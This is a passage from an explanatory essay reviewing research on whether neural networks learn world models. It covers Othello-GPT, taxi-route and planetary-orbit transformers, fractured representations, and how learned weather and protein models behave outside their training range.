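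In Pythia, the rules developed gradually during training, with no sign of a different method earlier. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, whereas the method taught in schools works on separate digits. Models that process one digit at a time might use a different method. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

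### Identical outputs, different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that how a network's overlapping rules are organised affects what it can learn next, even if they give the right answers. Its fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce networks with two defects. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

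Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. A network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an algorithm randomly changed the networks behind them. The researchers gave a second network the same architecture but random starting weights, and trained it conventionally to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical.

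The researchers then compared the networks' insides in two ways. First, they displayed each neuron's activity at every pixel as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear early and later layers build on them. The conventionally trained network contains a disorderly patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the final output. Second, they varied one connection strength at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some connections control recognisable features, such as how far the mouth opens, and most changes keep the skull symmetrical. In the other network, the changes distort the picture and almost always break the symmetry.

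Two programs show how this is possible. Both compute brightness from x, the distance from the centre line, which is negative on the left. The first uses the formula 3x² everywhere, while the second has one copy of the formula for the right and a separate copy for the left. Their outputs are the same for every x. If we change a single 3 to a 4 in each program, the first gives 16 at both x = 2 and x = −2, but the second gives 16 at one and 12 at the other.

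One extra measurement could eliminate the wrong rule in the falling stone example, but no test of outputs can distinguish the two skull networks, because they produce the same value for every pixel. The difference appears only when something changes the networks themselves, as further training does. In the terms of *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), two representations can be equivalent under observation and still differ under intervention.

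Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning is responsible. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, so later changes could build on it. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks than the originals when it was given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. This suggests aiming directly at a target may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

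No one has demonstrated the same contrast in a large model, because there is no well-organised equivalent to compare it with. Kumar and colleagues' examples from large models are inconsistent answers. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. These examples suggest fracture, but each comparison had only three trials per version, and replacing words is harder than replacing numbers if the model also tries to keep the sentence grammatical. The local rules in Othello-GPT and the arithmetic neurons are better evidence, since researchers found them by looking inside the models, but they don't show how much fracture remains in current models or how much harm it does. Kumar and colleagues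 also leave open whether a network trained on trillions of skulls, instead of one, would discover symmetry by itself.

### Pulleys and fruit

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) looked for world models in language models without examining their internals, using a pulley problem from psychologists who study how people imagine machines. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. It depends on how the ropes and pulleys connect, and extra pulleys that only redirect the rope don't increase it. The researchers gave Claude 3 Opus and three versions of GPT-4 each pulley diagram as drawing code.

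GPT-4o, the best of the models, stated the correct mechanical advantage 26.1% of the time. The answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. But the models' estimates tended to rise with the true value and were mostly unaffected by irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling. The number of pulleys predicted the estimates best, so the models were probably relying largely on counting pulleys.

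A second experiment paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts, so counting parts could not help. The models still picked the working system 80.7% of the time on average. Robertson and Wolff (2025) covered only these two experiments in an earlier summary, *LLMs have "mental" models*, and took them as evidence of latent world models. The longer study added a third, in which the useless system looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 50.8%, no better than chance. Apparently, they could detect disorder in a diagram but could not trace the force through it.

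These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The third experiment is still a good example of a control that removes the easy cues one by one. But as Robertson and Wolff acknowledge, we cannot tell from a model's answers alone what it represents internally.

More recent work on language models combines behavioural tests with probes and interventions. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a model is given a list of fruit names produced by a random walk on a hidden network, then a different task on the same network, such as finding the fruit two steps away in some direction. A representation counts as a world model in this study only if a probe can recover the network's structure from it and changing it changes the answer. As the paper's title indicates, a few worked examples can lead a model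 to use such a representation, so a model may have one without using it for a new task.

### Are rules and models rivals?

Much of the disagreement about Othello-GPT comes from confusing what the network represents with how it computes that representation. The probes and interventions show that the network represents the board and uses this representation to choose moves. The work on local rules shows how it computes the board. These findings are compatible, and the evidence for both is good. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly treats Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of the game.

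The blog post *The Heuristics Hypothesis* goes further and argues that a network needs only a bag of heuristics, because it can generalise by combining its rules in new ways. The subtraction example shows how this could work. There is also some evidence that networks learn more than rules about the current situation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that its choice of move in certain positions depends heavily on these representations.

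So enough overlapping rules can amount to a model of a domain's states, but it is more doubtful that they amount to a transferable world model. Mitchell compares Othello-GPT's rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets fairly well by adding circles to circles, and notes that the network could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning results also support this doubt, because their networks merged positions with the same legal moves.

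The difference would also matter if the rules changed. If discs could no longer trap others along diagonals, a conventional program that checks eight directions from each square would only need to drop four of them. In Othello-GPT, the diagonal rules are spread over many neurons, each tied to particular squares, and training on a few games under the new rules might correct only the neurons involved in those games.

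## Tests on orbits, city streets and board games

Probes and interventions show what a network represents during its original task, but not whether that representation is useful for other tasks. Keyon Vafa and co-authors have built the best-known tests of whether it is, using taxi routes, planetary orbits and Othello.

In the 2024 taxi study, Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next direction. The training data did not include the map.

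Some networks learned from shortest paths, some from "noisy" shortest paths that allowed for traffic, and some from random walks through the streets. All of them seemed to do very well. The next turn they rated most probable was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes on new trips were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path on 97% of new trips.

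The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. When that probability was 10%, the network trained on shortest paths completed only 8% of its trips.

### Merging and separating histories

A legal next turn is weak evidence that a model has a map, because different places can allow the same next move, as on the line of five positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations, using two metrics based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

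The compression metric measures whether a network treats different routes to the same state as equivalent. A state here is the current intersection together with the destination. The researchers take two routes to one state and have the network generate 30 continuations of the first. These should be just as acceptable after the second route, so the network passes if it then gives every turn in every continuation a probability above 1%.

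The distinction metric measures whether a network separates histories that lead to different states. Some continuations, such as "left, left" for positions 2 and 4 on the line, are legal from only one of the two states. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

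| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid trips, 10% detours | Valid trips, 75% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The network trained on random walks is clearly the best. It also had the most data, with 4.7 billion tokens (the units that a network reads and predicts, here mostly single directions) compared with 120 million for shortest paths. But the amount of data is probably not the main reason, since the network trained on noisy paths had 1.7 billion tokens and did no better than the one trained on shortest paths. Random walks also cover many situations that efficient routes never reach.

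Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li and colleagues' networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal moves. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression and the random-move network scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of games without an illegal move and the random-move network completed 97%. The internal studies found a representation of the board in networks of the random-move kind.

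In 2024, language models did badly on a similar test. In a puzzle about seating three people in three seats, GPT-4 always gave the right answer when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But Vafa and colleagues also gave it pairs of different clue lists that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether a further statement was consistent with each list. GPT-4 gave the same answer for both lists only 21% of the time.

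The compression metric is strict, because a pair fails if even one of its 30 continuations is bad. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of failing, only 55% of pairs would pass. The score also depends on the 1% threshold. Lowering it to 0.01% raises the random-walk network's compression score to 0.79, while its distinction scores stay at 1.00 and 0.97. These scores look much more like those of a network with a map, although still an imperfect one.

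Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes. They had the random-walk network generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of start and destination. Whenever a route included an illegal turn, their program added a street that would make it legal, choosing the one that best fitted the turns that followed. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes in which they had changed directions at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips in using a correct map.

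### Inside the taxi network

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) found a good map in the internal activity of the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current position from this activity at least 90% of the time.

The network also uses this information. In one experiment, the researchers changed the represented position from one intersection to another. Both were one move from the destination, but in different directions. The network then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it 8% of the time when the researchers inserted a random intersection instead. To test whether the network had learned the streets, they inserted an intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's representation grew most.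 This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct intersection was among the top five for 93.3%.

The network makes illegal turns mainly because it loses track of its position on this map. Each layer's activity is a list of 1,600 numbers, too few to give each of the more than 4,500 intersections a completely separate direction, so activating one intersection partly activates others. The signal for the true position is usually by far the strongest. But it weakens on long rides that are still far from the destination, and the network may then output a turn that is legal only at some other intersection. These situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the steps in the map-drawing test.

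This helps explain why the control with random errors was misleading. A turn that would be correct somewhere else is a different kind of error from a random change of direction, even if both occur equally often.

The compression score has a similar problem, because it partly measures how hard the rest of the ride is. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network represented the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, which lengthened the continuations, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

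Continually strengthening the correct position raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. It also raised success with adversarial detours, which use the network's least likely legal turn, from 63.1% to 71.9%. Much of the failure remained on both measures. The good map appeared only in the network trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths, so the original conclusion still looks right for those two.

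Some of the failure came from short training. Vafa and colleagues trained on the random walks for one pass, but in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that performance was still improving at that point. After six passes, their ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of trips with 75% random detours. They then added a second training task, in which a small extra network predicted the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next direction. This rewards the transformer for keeping everything it needs in its current state, instead of looking back through the whole route. The compression score rose to 0.71, and the share of trips completed rose to 95%.

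It is less clear whether predicting several directions at once also helps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this method improves the compression score, but Teoh and colleagues measured a score of 0.64, about the same as with ordinary training. The method did raise their model's success with detours to 95%.

### The inductive bias probe

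The taxi tests examine a network on its original task, or something close to it. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the network's internal activity. The idea is that a network with a world model should use that model's states when it generalises.

When a domain has a finite number of states, the test works as follows:

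1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a small set of histories with the labels of their states.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of histories across all the copies.

Write φ(x) for the state that history x leads to, and m(x) for a copy's prediction. The two scores are:

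- Respecting state: R = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))
- Distinguishing state: D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

As an invented example, take three histories on the line of five positions. History a ("right") and history b ("right, right, left") both lead to position 2, while history c ("right, right") leads to position 3. Suppose we fine-tune one copy of the model for each of the four ways to label the two positions.

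| Label of position 2 | Label of position 3 | Prediction for a | Prediction for b | Prediction for c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last copy gets b wrong. Histories a and b share a state, and their predictions agree in three of four rows, so R = 0.75. In the pairs a–c and b–c, the states differ, and the predictions agree in five of eight cases, so D = 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Without the mistake, R would be 1, and D would be 0.5 because random labels for two different states match half the time.

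Both scores are necessary, because a network that gives every history the same answer has R = 1 but D = 0, and one that answers each one by coin toss has D = 0.5 but also R = 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

All the networks tested on lines of two to five positions learned to predict legal moves perfectly, but their probe scores fell as the line grew. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.483 for respecting state and 0.677 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, scored 0.782 and 0.921.

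### Good orbits, bad forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, yielding 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (an R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

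In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, the researchers used a version of the probe that measures how far apart predictions are, not whether they are equal. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state as its input. After fine-tuning on small datasets, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

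The researchers then tested the transformer on a task that Newton's theory makes easy. The force between a planet and its sun is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers applied symbolic regression to the transformer's force predictions for five different samples of solar systems. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

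| Sample | Best formula for the predicted force, up to a constant |
| --- | --- |
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas themselves shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the search program always returns a formula, and three of the five don't even include distance. They mostly show that the transformer's predictions were too poor to fit any sensible law. The same search found the correct law all five times when the researchers applied it to the oracle's predictions, so the search was not at fault.

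A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model cannot work out the size of the force from positions alone. The researchers therefore included two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Within one orbit only the distance changes, so a system that knew the inverse-square law could calculate the other forces. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its force predictions still gave a false law, m₁/exp(r).

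Newton's law appears many times in the training data of language models, so Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the Sun at the origin, and the force at ten of them. The prompt described the planet's orbit but did not identify the ten numbers as forces. The model had to fill in the other 440 numbers. The test covered five solar systems.

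Anyone who guesses that the numbers are gravitational forces can calculate the rest from just one of them. In one of the systems, the value was 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet was 26.99 astronomical units (Earth–Sun distances) from the Sun. The planet's final position was 25.62 units away, so the value there should be 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × (26.99/25.62)², or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor. In the formulas that best fitted the answers of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the force was proportional to one of the masses and did not depend on distance.

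All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. The test checks whether they recognise when it applies, which is harder and arguably more important. But five solar systems is a small sample, and newer models have replaced all three models tested.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues compared networks pretrained to predict moves with networks that started the new tasks from random connection strengths. If pretraining had given a network a usable model of the board, it should have raised both scores.

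| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pretraining | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Pretrained on Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 |

In one type of network, pretraining made no real difference to the first score and clearly lowered the second. In each of the other four types, it raised the first score and lowered the second.

To find out which boards the networks were merging, Vafa and colleagues grouped pairs of different boards by whether they had the same legal moves. The pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.625 when the legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same. All five types of network showed this gap. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. When it got the board wrong, its answer often had the same legal moves as the right board. The networks seem to have learned enough about the board to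 work out the next move, and to have relied on this partial description in new tasks.

This is good evidence about how the networks generalise, but a low score for distinguishing state doesn't prove that a network doesn't use the board state. The labels are random, so a network can't infer the label of a board missing from its fine-tuning data. If it predicts from similar boards, which is sensible in most real tasks, it will give many different boards the same label and get a low score. The scores also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 and 0.363, and with 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853.

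On more natural tasks, pretraining helped a great deal:

| Task | Transformer without pretraining | Pretrained transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does Black or White have more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

So what the networks learned from predicting moves transfers to other questions about the board. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that networks with better probe scores also did better on these tasks. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.97, but they are weak evidence because they cover only five types of network.

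Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network and argue that it can be useful. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so when the network confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. It can then recover its true position from the earlier part of the route. The grouping appeared early in training and largely remained after the network could reliably tell individual intersections apart, so a network can group states by their legal moves and still represent each one separately.

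### From ellipses to forces

The orbit experiment left open whether transformers are unable to learn Newton's mechanics or whether something in the set-up prevented it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the set-up was the cause and identify three problems with it.

The first is how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. A transformer represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that starts random and changes during training. Neighbouring bins are 0.014 astronomical units apart, but their embeddings are initially as unrelated as those of any two bins, so the transformer has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

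It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the coordinates from the original transformer's embeddings, and got an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from these readings broke up into four fuzzy clusters. Calculating a force requires the distance to the Sun, which is hard to work out without an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer may have stored a better map in a form that a linear probe can't read. Its excellent predictions suggest that it had accurate information about position somewhere.

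They studied the problem further on simple waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Enlarging the embeddings beyond about eight numbers hardly helped. Using fewer bins helped a lot but made the positions less precise.

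Vafa and colleagues had tried giving the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, but this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors accumulate, which is the second problem. To predict a long orbit, a transformer has to use its own predictions as input, and after a few dozen steps the predicted planet may fall into the Sun or fly away. Bins keep these errors from building up as much because they round every prediction to one of a fixed set of values.

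The solution was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training while still requiring the correct next position, so that the transformer learns to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, the continuous-coordinate version beat the binned version at every training set size. Without noise, it could lose to the best binned version when there was a lot of data, as in the original experiment.

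Even then, the transformer did not learn Newton's mechanics. It could use up to 100 earlier positions, and linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from the model's internal representations. It worked as Kepler might have, by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it.

The third problem was therefore the length of the context, the number of earlier positions that the transformer can use. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough if the time step Δt is short:

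next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. For example, a planet moves on a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where GM = 1, with a time step of 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the last term adds (−0.04, 0), giving (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

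When Liu and colleagues limited the context to two positions, the internal representations changed:

| Earlier positions available | Probe accuracy for the ellipse (R²) | Probe accuracy for the force (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They used linear probes at many points in the network to detect the total force and its two components, and reported the best result for each. An R² of 0.9 leaves a hundred times as much of the variation unexplained as an R² of 0.999. The representation changed gradually from one kind to the other at context lengths between 2 and 100.

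These results show that the failure is not inherent to transformers, since an ordinary transformer can represent gravitational forces without being given the law of gravity. The remedy also required much less built-in physics than an earlier success that Vafa and colleagues cite, in which Lemos and colleagues (2023) built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design.

But a probe shows only that the force can be read from the network's activity, whereas Vafa and colleagues' experiment tested whether the network could use what it had learned to predict forces from a few examples. Probing also requires researchers to know what to look for, as Liu and colleagues point out, so it would not reveal an unknown law.

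Liu and colleagues' task was also easier. All of their orbits had a single planet and the same sun, with GM always equal to 1, so the transformer could learn the acceleration at each position without representing the sun's mass. Kepler's third law has the same limitation. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass, so a model needs at least three positions, rather than two, to work out the acceleration and from that the mass.

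Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs only two. The assumption that the recent past is enough to predict the next step is reasonable in much of physics, but the predictions gave no reason to make it. The transformer with a context of 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose the context length by prediction error alone would have picked the longer one and ended up with the Keplerian network.

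## Scientific prediction systems outside their training range

Researchers built the orbit and taxi networks to test them. Systems that forecast the weather or predict how drugs bind to proteins have practical uses, and some of their most important predictions concern cases unlike any on record.

The falling stone illustrates three ways a case can be new. Suppose a learner has seen falls of one, two and three seconds on Earth, and of one second on the Moon. Predicting a 2.5-second fall on Earth is interpolation, because 2.5 seconds lies between durations the learner has seen there. Predicting a three-second fall on the Moon is recombination, because the learner has seen that duration and that place, but never together. Predicting a ten-second fall is extrapolation, because it is longer than any fall in the training data.

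### Storms stronger than any in training

A learned weather model takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state 6 to 24 hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model gives a longer forecast. The training data usually cover about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. By many common measures, the learned models now forecast better than the best physics-based ones, using a tiny fraction of the computation (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*).

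The cleanest test of extrapolation comes from Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Sun and colleagues trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on different selections of the data from 1979 to 2015. One selection left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. A control selection left out a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms.

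The test was to forecast 20 Category 5 storms, with pressures below 970 hPa. The control version did about as well as the version trained on everything. In the version trained without strong storms, the typical forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks as well as the other versions did, so the usual accuracy scores did not reveal this failure.

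The training data still included many deep storms outside the tropics, so low pressure was not new to the model. But this data did not help it with tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

The training data for two further versions excluded strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both versions predicted that every test storm in the affected basin would intensify, and many of their pressure forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, the forecasts matched those of the fully trained version for 3 of 13 storms. This is partly successful recombination, since the training data included strong cyclones elsewhere and other weather in the affected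 basin, but no strong cyclones there.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the predicted winds and pressures fitted each other. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, they approximately satisfy

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

where V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, g is the strength of gravity and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, at 20° latitude, a surface of equal pressure should rise about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards. The forecasts broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the model had trained on all the storms. So FourCastNet could forecast strong cyclones fairly well without representing one of the main physical balances in them.

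### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm, but the models GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models did this without extrapolating, because the training data included similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. The paper calls learning from such storms translocation, which is a form of recombination.

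To test this, they fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm of rain. The forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. This shows that the forecast depended on rainfall amounts from other places. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data taught GraphCast a false ceiling on rain, which might also have lowered the forecast of a model that could extrapolate. Removing the storms altogether, as in the cyclone experiment, avoids this problem.

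GraphCast is also unreliable near the top of its training range. In five other storms that brought 90 to 100 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. One reason may be that such storms are rare. Another is that learned models tend to smooth out small-scale detail, and extreme rain is often very local.

### Artificial disturbances

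An earlier study gives a more favourable picture of what learned weather models represent. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) started Pangu-Weather from an average of many years' weather, which is smoother than any real day, and added a disturbance in one place. Its effects spread outwards at realistic speeds. Hakim and Masanam had expected an immediate response all over the globe, because nothing in the training prevented it.

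In one experiment, researchers lowered the pressure in a patch of the upper air but left the wind unchanged. Outside the deep tropics, wind and pressure are normally close to balance, so this starting point never occurs in nature. One hour into the forecast, air was flowing towards the low pressure at about 5 metres per second. Over the next few hours the wind turned to the right, as the Earth's rotation makes it do in the Northern Hemisphere, until it blew almost around the low instead of into it.

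In another experiment, the researchers placed weak low-pressure systems over the tropical Atlantic. Only those more than about 5 hPa below normal grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour, even a strong initial system decayed. These responses would be unexpected from a model that had only memorised typical storm tracks.

The agreement with known physics is qualitative, since Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. It is compatible with the cyclone results because Pangu-Weather had to handle an unfamiliar combination of ordinary winds, pressures and humidities, while FourCastNet had to predict intensities absent from its training data for the tropics.

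### Newer weather models

Learned models do better on extreme weather in more recent comparisons, but none of these repeats the test in which strong storms were withheld from training. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading European physics-based forecast still beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other learned models on record-breaking events. Six months later, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for record heat, in every region and at every forecast length tested.

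The main difference is that Wessel and colleagues tested models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. If temperatures of 40°C and 44°C are equally likely, a model trained to minimise its average squared error will predict 42°C. If the existing record is 43°C, the model will never forecast a new one in this situation, even if it has represented the odds perfectly. Their objection to judging learned models on single forecasts is convincing. But neither result settles whether the models extrapolate, because a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data.

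*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's cyclone forecasts from FGN with those of the European physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. FGN forecast the location better for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. It reproduced the tendency of stronger winds to accompany lower pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Its training had scored each variable at each place separately, so it did not directly reward this relationship. However, matching this correlation is a much looser requirement than satisfying the equation that FourCastNet's forecasts broke.

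Better data can largely fix the weak winds. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained a related model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the European ensemble, and it predicted intensity better than a specialised high-resolution US model. This large practical advance came from widening the training range rather than extrapolating beyond it.

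### More accurate, less physical

Greater accuracy can even come with less physical realism. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible over several days, because friction and mixing erase small differences over time, and a reversed simulation therefore amplifies every small error until it breaks down. Yet their backward model remained skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward model.

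The models also lack the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow extremely fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. A network can learn how these processes typically influence large weather patterns without reproducing the errors they amplify, which would also explain its accuracy.

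A test of the idea used a simplified system of equations in which the small scales could be included or removed. Networks trained on complete data showed something like the butterfly effect and failed at running backwards, as they should, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger than those of networks trained without the small scales. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that advances in 24-hour steps made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version behaved more physically but was skilful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop could come from errors accumulating over 24 times as many steps.

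As with the orbit networks, selecting weather models by forecast accuracy alone would favour the less physical ones.

### Molecules that should not bind

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket of a protein, called a binding site. Any small molecule that binds there is called a ligand. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's structure and the ligand's position together. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 38% for the best earlier learned method.

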